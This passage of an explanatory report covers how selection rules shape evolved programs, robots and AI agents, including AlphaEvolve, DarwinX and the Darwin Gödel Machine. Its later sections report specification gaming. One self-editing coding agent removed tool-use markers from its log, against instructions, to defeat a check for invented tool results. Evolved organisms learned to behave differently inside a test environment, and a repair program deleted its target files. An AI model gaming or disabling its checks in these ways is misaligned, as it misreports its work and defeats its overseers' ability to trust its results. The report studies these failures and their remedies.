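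Under proportional selection, a program's chance of being the parent of each new copy is its share of the total score. The best program has 10 of the 20 points, so it can expect half of the five copies, or 2.5. Under tournament selection, the system draws two programs at random, possibly the same one twice, and copies the one with the higher score. The best program wins if it is drawn at least once, so its chance of winning each tournament is 1 − (4/5)² = 0.36, and it can expect 1.8 of the five copies. Under truncation selection, the system copies only the programs above a cutoff, here the best two, and treats them equally.

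| Score | Expected copies, proportional | Expected copies, tournament of two | Expected copies, truncation to the best two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Average score after exact copying | 6.5 | 5.6 | 7 |

The programs and their scores are the same in every column, but the average score rises by 2.5, 1.6 or 3 points depending on the rule. A designer can also adjust the pressure within a rule. With tournaments of three, the best program gets 2.44 copies on average. If truncation keeps only the best program, the average score rises to 10, but no variation is left for the next round.

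Proportional selection depends on the numerical values of the scores. If the designer adds 100 points to every score, the best program's expected copies fall from 2.5 to 1.06, and the average score rises by only 0.1. If the best program's score is 1,000 instead of 10, its expected copies rise to 4.95 out of five. Neither change alters the results of the other two rules, because they use only the order of the scores.

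These differences add up over many rounds. Suppose one program in a thousand scores ten per cent higher than the rest, which all score the same. With exact copying and average luck, its descendants make up more than half the population after 73 rounds of proportional selection, 10 rounds of two-program tournaments, or 4 rounds of truncation to the top fifth. Stronger selection also makes the program less likely to be lost by chance in the first round. If the system draws parents independently, the probability of loss is about 33 per cent under proportional selection, 14 per cent under tournaments and 0.7 per cent under truncation. But after four rounds of truncation, most of the population descends from one program, and if that program can't improve further, few alternatives remain.

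### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that describes how any of these rules affects any trait that can be measured as a number. Suppose there are n programs, and program i has trait value z_i and leaves w_i copies. Copies may differ from their parent, so let d_i be the average trait value of program i's copies minus z_i, which is zero if copying is exact. A bar or an E denotes an average over the n parents.

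The new generation has Σ w_i = n w̄ members, and the w_i copies of program i have an average trait value of z_i + d_i. The new average is therefore

z̄′ = Σ w_i (z_i + d_i) / (n w̄) = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wd)/w̄.

The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and it equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. So E(wz) = Cov(w, z) + w̄ z̄. Substituting this and subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the Price equation:

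z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wd)/w̄.

The first term is the change due to some programs leaving more copies than others. The second is the change due to copies differing from their originals.

For example, suppose four variants with trait values 0, 1, 2 and 3 leave 1, 1, 2 and 4 copies. The average trait value is 1.5 and the average number of copies is 2. The average of the products is (0 + 1 + 4 + 12)/4 = 4.25, so the covariance is 4.25 − 1.5 × 2 = 1.25, and the first term is 1.25/2 = 0.625. With exact copying, the average trait value rises from 1.5 to 2.125. If copying lowers the trait by 0.2 each time, the second term is −0.2, and the average rises only to 1.925.

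The equation also explains Brandon's population of twelve, in which fitter individuals left more offspring but the population did not change. If the three levels of the trait are 1, 2 and 3, the first term is +1/3. Four of the twelve offspring are born one level below their parents, so the second term is −1/3, and the two terms cancel.

Under proportional selection with exact copying, the trait can be the score itself. Copies are then proportional to the score s, and the equation reduces to

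s̄′ − s̄ = Var(s)/s̄.

In the example of five programs, dividing the variance of 10 by the average of 4 gives the rise of 2.5. Adding 100 points to every score leaves the variance at 10 but raises the average to 104, which is why selection almost stopped.

The Price equation is true of any set of numbers, so no experiment could refute it. It can't predict the next generation unless something else determines how many copies each variant will leave and how the copies will differ. If w counts actual copies, the first term includes luck as well as selection. The equation is useful because it separates two causes of change that are easy to confuse, and because it applies to traits the designer didn't think to score.

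### Traits that nobody scores

Suppose the four variants in the example also differ in length, with 50, 50, 60 and 80 instructions. Nobody scores length, but the programs that leave the most copies happen to be long. The average length rises from 60 to (50 + 50 + 2 × 60 + 4 × 80)/8 = 67.5 instructions. The first term of the Price equation depends only on the covariance between length and number of copies, regardless of what causes that covariance.

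If the number of copies rises in a straight line with the scored trait z and doesn't otherwise depend on an unscored trait u, then with exact copying

ū′ − ū = (Cov(z, u)/Var(z)) × (z̄′ − z̄).

The fraction is the slope of u against z. If programs have on average three more lines of unused code for every extra point of the scored trait, a one-point rise in the trait's average adds three lines to the average program. A harmful trait also increases this way as long as its covariance with the number of copies remains positive.

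How long an unscored trait keeps spreading with a scored one depends on why the two go together. If they merely occur in the same programs, recombination or a new variant that has only one of them can separate them. If the same piece of code affects both, recombination can't separate them. If the unscored trait raises the score, selection favours it just as it would a trait the designer had named.

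The robots in the maze evolved an unscored trait of this last kind. Their round bodies could drive equally well in either direction, and the fitness function didn't specify one. But in all three populations the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that led with two sensors were more likely to hit corners. They also settled at about half their maximum speed, and another 100 generations didn't make them faster. When the researchers increased the speed artificially, the robots crashed more often, since their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds. Without this test, the researchers couldn't have told from a covariance alone whether driving slowly helped or just happened to occur in good drivers.

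In another experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, robots earned points for turning their wheels fast and staying away from walls. A trial lasted 150 time steps, but a robot's simulated battery ran down in 50 unless the robot recharged it by crossing a black patch in one corner. The fitness function gave no points for recharging, and standing on the patch earned very little because it was close to the walls. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely, returned to the patch when about a tenth of the charge was left, and stayed only long enough to turn round.

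Similarly, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) found in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* that organisms in one Avida population evolved a way to count their steps, though counting was only indirectly related to fitness.

Traits can also disappear when they stop affecting the score. In a contest between two populations of robots, researchers scored predators by how quickly they caught the prey and prey by how long they escaped. In one run, the predators lost the ability to avoid walls because they had become so good at catching prey that they nearly always did so before they would have hit one. The prey later changed their tactics, and the predators then evolved to wait against a wall. The same scoring rule favoured different traits over time because each population's scores depended on the other's behaviour.

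### Rewarding the steps toward a hard task

A fitness function may give the best program the highest score without the population ever evolving that program. In the experiments in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), the hardest task was a logic function called EQU. A program had to read two 32-bit strings and output a string with a 1 wherever they matched and a 0 wherever they differed. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus instructions that move the data to the right places.

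Each population had 3,600 programs and started from an ancestor of 50 instructions that could copy itself but couldn't perform any logic function. The researchers rewarded nine functions with extra processor time. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by 2^n, where n is the smallest number of nand operations the function needs. The simplest functions doubled processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program received each reward once, and the rewards multiplied together, so performing all nine functions multiplied its processor time by 2^25, or about 34 million.

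The researchers changed only the rewards between experiments:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tested more programs than the populations rewarded for all nine functions. They tested about 21.5 million different programs each on average, compared with 12.2 million, because their programs were usually shorter and reproduced faster. But no program gained processor time by performing part of the task, so in terms of the Price equation, progress toward EQU had no positive covariance with the number of copies a program made. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, far below the 46 per cent with all the rewards.

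The middle row covers 36 environments with ten populations each, and EQU evolved at least once in every environment. So no particular simpler function or pair of functions was necessary. Programs could evolve EQU in many ways, as long as enough of the simpler functions earned rewards.

In one successful population, EQU first appeared at the 111th step on the line of descent from the ancestor, where a step is a generation in which a program differed from its parent. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful changes were small, and they may have spread because useful changes soon arose in the same programs.

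The 110th step was much more harmful because it removed one of the simplest functions, which halved the program's processor time. The next mutation produced EQU, which multiplied processor time by 32, but destroyed a function that had multiplied it by 4, so the net gain was a factor of 8. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. A harmful mutation can therefore be necessary for a later improvement, though only two programs had this one before EQU appeared, and chance could easily have eliminated them.

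The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Of these, 35 were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also necessary for simpler functions. This is strong evidence that EQU evolved from code that selection had already preserved for other reasons.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that the experiment that rewarded only EQU confirms this. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but a designer who wants a similar result needs to know some simpler tasks whose solutions are useful parts of the harder one. Rewarding partial success isn't always enough. Partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference to Cicala and colleagues' populations, possibly because an almost correct polynomial need not contain reusable code, while a program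 that performs a simpler logic function does.

### Whose success counts

In Avida, each program earned its own rewards. When agents affect each other's scores, the designer also has to decide how to group them and whether to select individuals or groups.

Floreano and Keller report an experiment in which groups of ten robots pushed tokens toward a white wall. A single robot could push a small token, which earned one point for that robot alone. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned one point for every robot in the group. Groups of unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while groups of robots with identical genomes mostly pushed large ones.

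The scoring rule was the same in both cases, but a token's value to a genome depended on whether the robots were clones. In a group of clones, a large token earned ten points for the genome that all the robots shared, while a small token earned it one. In a mixed group, either token earned one point for the genome of a robot that pushed it, and the large token was harder to move. Pushing large tokens also helped the other genomes in the group, but that didn't make the pusher's genome more common than the others.

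In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) varied both relatedness and the level of selection. Simulated robots in colonies of ten looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. The food and the poison both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. For each time step, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see. Helping others find the food could lower a robot's own score, because only eight of the ten robots could feed at once.

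The researchers used truncation in every experiment. For individual selection, they took the best 200 of 1,000 robots as parents. For colony selection, they took all 200 robots from the best 20 colonies. They tested each method on colonies of clones and on colonies of unrelated robots, running 20 populations for 500 generations for each combination. For comparison, they repeated the experiments with the blue lights disabled.

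Letting robots communicate with lights improved their colonies' performance in three of the four combinations. Colonies of unrelated robots under individual selection did worse with lights, even though the fitness function still rewarded only feeding and avoiding poison. These robots evolved to shine their lights far from the food, which drew competitors away because most populations were still attracted to blue light. That attraction probably arose because robots lit up at random in early generations, so there was more light where they had gathered to feed.

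Scoring whole colonies can work worse than scoring individual robots. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection did worst of all, probably because poor foragers became parents if their colony did well, and good foragers were excluded if it did poorly. This weakens the covariance between a robot's ability and its number of copies. The problem doesn't occur among clones because every robot in a colony has the same genome, and the colony's average measures that genome more reliably than one robot's score.

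The fitness function also didn't determine which signal evolved. Among clones under colony selection, robots in 12 populations lit up near the food and were attracted to blue light. Robots in the other eight lit up near the poison, and in seven of those populations they avoided the light. The food signal worked better, averaging about 260 points compared with 197, but none of the eight populations switched to it in the last 200 generations. If only the signal or only the response changed, robots would respond wrongly to each other's lights and their scores would fall.

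A later study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), examined unrelated robots under individual selection more closely. At first the robots lit up at random, and because they gathered at the food, their light showed others where the food was. The amount of information in the light peaked in generation 16. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark near the food, since lighting up attracted competitors. But the robots never stopped lighting up there completely. In the last ten generations, about 61 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, while 11 per cent did so more than half the time.

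Mitri and colleagues explain why robots kept lighting up near the food by a change in selection pressure. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food did them less harm and selection against it weakened. Random mutations could then keep restoring the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but the direct evidence is modest. The correlation between attraction to light and selection against lighting up averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of 20 populations. A test with a hundredth of the mutation rate supports part of the explanation. Robots lit up near the food 8 per cent of the time instead of 12, but the light was just as informative because more of them were feeding there.

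Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, measured how closely related simulated robots must be for altruism to evolve. The robots pushed food items to a wall in groups of eight. For each item, a robot could keep a reward c or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward b. A robot's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its score. The researchers tested five ratios of c to b at each of five levels of relatedness, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (clones), and ran 20 populations of each combination for 500 generations.

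Sharing became common when relatedness was greater than c/b and rare when it was lower, as Hamilton's rule, a formula from evolutionary biology, predicts. When c/b was 0.01, unrelated robots still shared almost nothing, while groups with any positive relatedness shared nearly everything. When relatedness equalled c/b, average sharing stayed near its starting level of one half, but the populations differed much more from each other, as expected from drift when selection favours neither behaviour.

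*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast in pairs of robots. In all ten simulations with unrelated partners, the robots became efficient foragers that actively avoided helping, while clones evolved to help each other often. Together, these experiments are good evidence that a designer can't tell from the scoring rule alone whether agents will cooperate. Cooperation also depends on which agents work together and how similar they are, which the designer may have decided for other reasons.

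### When a language model proposes the variants

The Avida programs varied through random changes, and the robots through both random changes and recombination. A language model can instead read a program and its score, then suggest an improvement. Such edits can make the second term of the Price equation positive. If edits to the four variants in the earlier example raised the trait by 0.2 instead of lowering it, the average would rise from 1.5 to 2.325 in one round.

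*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of this kind at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later study that used the system, calls the evaluator the "fitness function". The system picks some of the better programs so far, language models edit them, and the evaluator scores the results. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the fast model Gemini Flash provides a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro provides higher-quality suggestions.

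*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps only correct programs that rank near the top while preserving variety. One method keeps several populations separate, like the 32 grids that Cicala and colleagues used. Another, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs into categories by features such as length and keeps the best in each category. A long program then competes with other long programs and can survive even if a short one has a higher score. This limits the loss of variety that truncation causes.

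AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The ordinary method uses 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's method needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Large matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied in the same way, so the work for N × N matrices grows roughly as N^2.792 instead of N^2.807. The improvement is small, but anyone can check it exactly. The researchers also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics.

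Such problems suit imposed selection because a short program can check an answer and give the same score every time, though writing that program may be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They made much of their knowledge of the problem explicit only after they saw what the system produced.

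*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies selection to AI agents, whose scores are less reliable. An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, stored notes and control code around the model. DarwinX never changes the model. It requests a small addition to the harness, runs the new version on a set of tasks, and then keeps or rejects it.

A version's score on a task is the fraction of several attempts that succeed. For a new version to qualify, its scores must add up to more than its parent's, and its losses on individual tasks must add up to no more than a limit, δ. Suppose the parent succeeds in 5, 3 and 0 of five attempts at three tasks, and the new version in 4, 4 and 2. The scores change by −0.2, +0.2 and +0.4, so the net gain is 0.4 and the losses are 0.2. The new version qualifies if δ is at least 0.2. Without this limit, an edit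 that solved two new tasks could spread even if it broke an old one.

An AI system then reads the evidence and decides whether to promote the new version, which must pass further tests before it can guide the search. These tests are necessary because selection favours lucky scores. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and 20 different edits don't change that rate. If each edited version gets three attempts, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93 per cent. On new attempts, that version and its copies should still succeed only half the time on average. DarwinX therefore typically screens versions with three attempts per task and confirms the promising ones with five.

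The system usually picks the confirmed version with the largest accumulated gain as the next parent, which is very strong truncation selection. To keep other options open, it sometimes picks a parent from the wider population, and it stores weaker versions in an archive. It can also merge versions that solve different tasks, but it keeps the merged version only if that version solves every task its parents solved.

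Zhang and colleagues compared the original and evolved harnesses on three benchmarks, using the same language model for both harnesses on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Tasks in the final test | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | The same 89 tasks that guided selection | 75.5% | 83.2% |
| TerminalWorld | 41 new tasks of the same kind | 61.0% | 68.3% |
| WebArena-Infinity | 1,260 real tasks, after selection on 300 synthetic ones | 43.5% | 93.0% |

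The WebArena-Infinity result is the most convincing, because the gain is large, the tasks were new and the researchers counted successes that broke their rules as failures. On TerminalWorld, the evolved harness solved only three more tasks than the original, a difference that could easily be chance. The Terminal-Bench comparison isn't fully matched, because the original harness ran at the model's default effort setting and the evolved one at high effort. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that a different harness scored only 78.0 per cent with the same model at an even higher setting. They also ran the harness from Terminal-Bench with another model on the SWE-bench Verified programming tasks. It solved 84.2 per cent, compared with 80.8 per cent for a reference harness.

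DarwinX has an imposed fitness function, as this report uses the term, because people chose the tasks, the scoring and the limit on losses, and the system selects which versions to copy. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say they mean "natural selection" literally, because nobody picks the winners by hand or shows the agent the official solutions.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to selection rather than good suggestions from the language model. In the WebArena-Infinity run, the system kept 26 changes and reversed 36, so testing removed many of the model's proposed edits. But the system rejected every merger, and the gains came from a short line of successive versions, which a search without a population might have found too. On TerminalWorld, four specialised versions solved between 24 and 27 of the new tasks, and the merged version solved 28. This is consistent with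 a benefit from keeping several lineages, but one extra task is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the archive, the choice of parents and the merging separately. Running the same number of proposals with a single lineage, and again with randomly chosen parents, would help to measure what each contributes.

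## When the score and the intended trait come apart

A fitness function can only use measurable quantities, and the trait a designer wants is often hard to measure. For example, someone who wants programs that repair software usually counts how many tests the repaired software passes. A program can raise this count by making better repairs, but also by guessing what the tests check or by interfering with them. Selection favours these methods equally if they raise the count by the same amount.

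### How much of a gain is real

Let a program's score be T + G, where T is the intended trait, measured in points, and G is anything else that raises the score. Suppose that T and G are independent, that copies inherit both exactly, and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The earlier formula for unscored traits, which comes from the Price equation, then gives the change in T as the change in the score times Cov(T + G, T)/Var(T + G). Because T and G are independent, the covariance is simply Var(T), so

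share of the gain that goes to T = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(G)).

With normal distributions, this holds for any rule that picks parents by score alone, because the average T at each score rises linearly with the score.

If Var(T) is 1 and Var(G) is 0.25, the share is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. If Var(T) later falls to 0.1 and Var(G) rises to 0.9, the share drops to 10 per cent. Variation in T shrinks as selection spreads the easy improvements to every program. Selection also reduces variation in G, but copying errors or edits may keep supplying new ways to raise the score after real improvements have become rare.

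This change is hard to detect from the score alone. Copying only the top fifth of a large population raises the average score by about 1.4 standard deviations. With the first pair of variances, the score rises by 1.57 points and T by 1.25. With the second, the score still rises by 1.40 points, but T rises by only 0.14.

T can even fall. If whatever raises G also damages T, the two have a negative covariance, C, and the share becomes

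(Var(T) + C) / (Var(T) + Var(G) + 2C).

With variances of 0.1 and 0.9 and C = −0.2, this ratio is −0.1/0.6, so the intended trait falls by a sixth of a point for every point the score rises.

The formula also assumes that G varies smoothly, which isn't true when a rare trick earns a huge score. Suppose T has a standard deviation of 1 across 1,000 programs, and one program with average T has a trick worth ten points. The best of the others will score about 3.2 points above average. If the designer copies only the top scorer, every program in the next generation will have the trick, and none will be better at the intended task than the average program was before.

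### Creatures and programs that exploited their scores

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected experimental results. In many, the fitness function rewarded something its designer hadn't intended. Lehman and colleagues relate these cases to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

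In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, moving fast for a short time. Some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that falling no longer earned points.

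Peter Krcah tried to evolve jumping in a similar system. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This typically produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well, but they weren't jumping either. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and they fell head first while the foot of the pole swung into the air. Scoring the lowest point of the whole body at each moment might have prevented this, because a falling creature's head is near the ground.

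GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. When researchers tested whether a faulty sorting program's output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. One program deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score. The researchers eventually obtained working repairs by correcting the tests or forbidding certain behaviour.

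The flaw can also be in how the experimenter presents the task. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. They rewarded eating food and punished eating poison. They also changed which objects were edible in every generation, so that a network couldn't inherit the answer. But food and poison always alternated, so networks with almost no connections did well by eating after a punishment and abstaining after a reward, whatever the object was. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

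Charles Ofria ran an experiment in Avida to study tolerance of mutations without letting organisms also evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, which let faster mutants pass the test.

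He then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one. Some tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test, and it could benefit from the task afterwards. As long as the test was separate, an organism did best by copying itself slowly in the test and quickly everywhere else. He fixed this by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

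These accounts show that such failures happen in many kinds of system, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions by researchers they had asked for surprising stories. They believe that the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what a researcher means to select and what the score selects, but this is an informed impression, not a count. The accounts are better evidence that one fix may not be enough, since Krcah's creatures and Ofria's organisms both exploited the first fix too.

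### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The same problem occurs when AI agents edit their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a different group than DarwinX, describes the system of coding agents that Lo and Zhao cite as an example of directed search. The system is named after computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests it.

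As in DarwinX, the language model never changes, only the code that directs it. The system starts with one agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks parents from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a parent's failed attempt at a task and suggests one improvement to its code.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a new version of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code.

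An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its success rate, α, and on n, the number of its offspring that can edit code. The system gives it the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and draws parents in proportion to their weights, leaving out any agent with a perfect score. An agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40 per cent and has no offspring gets 0.27, so it is 2.7 times as likely to be the next parent. Even an agent that solves only 20 per cent gets 0.05 if it has no offspring.

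In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disputes the suggestion that the system is close to uncontrolled evolution, because people chose the tasks and this rule, and the agents can't change either.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults and feature requests from real Python projects, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried three restricted versions:

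| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps no archive and always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter most. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored worse than their own parents, and a rule that always picks the best agent would probably have abandoned both ancestors. But the full system's score on this benchmark comes from a single run of about two weeks, so the exact differences are uncertain. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

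The best Polyglot agent gained 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided selection. In further tests on the whole benchmark, it gained 16.5 points, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, so about two-thirds of the measured gain carried over. The whole benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the share would be lower on new tasks if the agent did better on the 50. The rest of the gain probably came from lucky scores and changes that suited those 50 tasks.

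The evolved agents also did better on the benchmark that hadn't guided their selection. The agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, and the one evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Results with other language models were mixed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench Verified scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 for the original agent. But with either of two other models, the agent evolved on Polyglot beat the original by only a little over one point. Much of its improvement evidently depended on the model it had evolved with.

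Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to evolve agents that don't invent tool results, and one agent exploited the score outright. When a language model has to process very long text, it sometimes writes out a tool command and a made-up result without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers' code put markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked whether the model's ordinary text contained imitations of the markers. An agent scored up to 2 points, averaged over three tasks, for avoiding imitations and actually using its tools.

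One agent scored 1.67 after its lineage had developed real countermeasures, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them. Removing them kept the check from detecting invented tool use but did not fix the problem. Although this is only one case, it fits the example of the rare trick, since the trick took fewer changes than the real improvement and earned a higher score. The researchers discovered the trick by examining what the agent did.

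They found no sign of such tricks in the main coding runs, although the model that suggested improvements could see the benchmark's private tests. The gains on other benchmarks support this finding, since solutions written for particular tests wouldn't have helped there.

The system also assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that instead guides selection with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The paper presents this as an approximation to the original Gödel machine. The measure should help when an agent with a modest score tends to produce good descendants. But if it depends on the descendants' benchmark scores, faults in the benchmark will still affect which agents succeed. *Hyper Algorithm Design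 Agent* (2026) describes another later system, Hyperagents, which lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them.

### When the tests themselves are faulty

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked its 500 problems, and assumed that all of them were solvable. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems it audited, or 59.4 per cent. The audit covered problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark, and the other 362 problems may include more.

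The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular way of writing the solution. One problem was to make a diagram tool read type information in Python code. The tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others.

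A test that no agent can pass wastes computing time but doesn't affect selection, because every agent gets the same score on it. A test does affect selection if some agents can pass it for the wrong reason. Suppose 16 problems in a set of 100 have faulty tests. One agent solves 60 of the other 84 problems and passes none of the faulty tests. A second agent solves only 55 of the 84, but it often guesses which names or extra features a project's developers would have added, so it passes eight of the faulty tests. The second agent scores 63 and the first scores 60, so selection favours the agent that is worse at the intended task.

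This effect should grow as agents improve. An agent that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent, so any further gain would have to come from those. The DarwinX harness that Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce tested on this benchmark scored 84.2 per cent. If they used all 500 problems, at least three of its successes were on problems marked faulty in the audit. This doesn't imply cheating, because a correct solution may happen to pass a faulty test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 50 per cent, far below 83.6, so faulty tests probably account for little of its gain.

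OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the official solution or exact details of at least some problems, which means the models had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Memorised solutions could strongly affect selection among different models. They should matter less when all the agents use the same model, although some prompts may draw out more of what the model remembers than others.

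OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but retracted this advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, while the automated review put the figure at 4.1 per cent. For selection, tests that accept bad work are probably worse than tests that reject good work, because they let an agent succeed with less effort.

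### Using more measures and better tests

One remedy is to average several measures of the same trait. Suppose each of k measures equals T plus its own G, and the Gs are independent and have equal variance. Averaging then divides the variance of G by k. With the earlier variances of 0.1 for T and 0.9 for G, nine measures would raise the share of the gain that goes to T from 10 per cent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/9), or 50 per cent. Each evaluation would take about nine times as much work, and averaging doesn't help against a trick that raises all nine measures at once.

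A designer can instead keep the measures separate, and discard a program only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on one. A program that scores low on most measures can then survive by doing well on one, which may preserve a useful intermediate step. But selection weakens quickly as measures are added. If the measures are unrelated, about 5 programs out of 100 survive on average with two measures, and about 14 with three. The rule also protects some exploits, because a program with the single best score on any measure is never discarded. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, note that adding objectives can make a problem harder.

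Hiding the test also helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found that tricks were less common when they hid the code that checked for invented tool use from their agents, but the agent with the perfect score still appeared. Hiding a test makes it harder for an agent to plan a trick, but tricks can also arise from random changes. Ofria's organisms had no access to the code that tested them, and selection still preserved the mutations that happened to get them through. A set of tasks that plays no part in selection is safer, as long as the designer doesn't start using its results to choose which agents to copy.

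New or private tests reduce the advantage of memorised answers, but they take a lot of work to write and check. OpenAI's first audit needed more than 800 reviews, because at least six people reviewed each of the 138 problems. Changing the tests also makes scores harder to compare. If two agents can each solve half of all possible problems, and each faces its own random set of 50, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Giving both agents the same new problems in each round reduces this noise, but scores from different rounds still aren't directly comparable.

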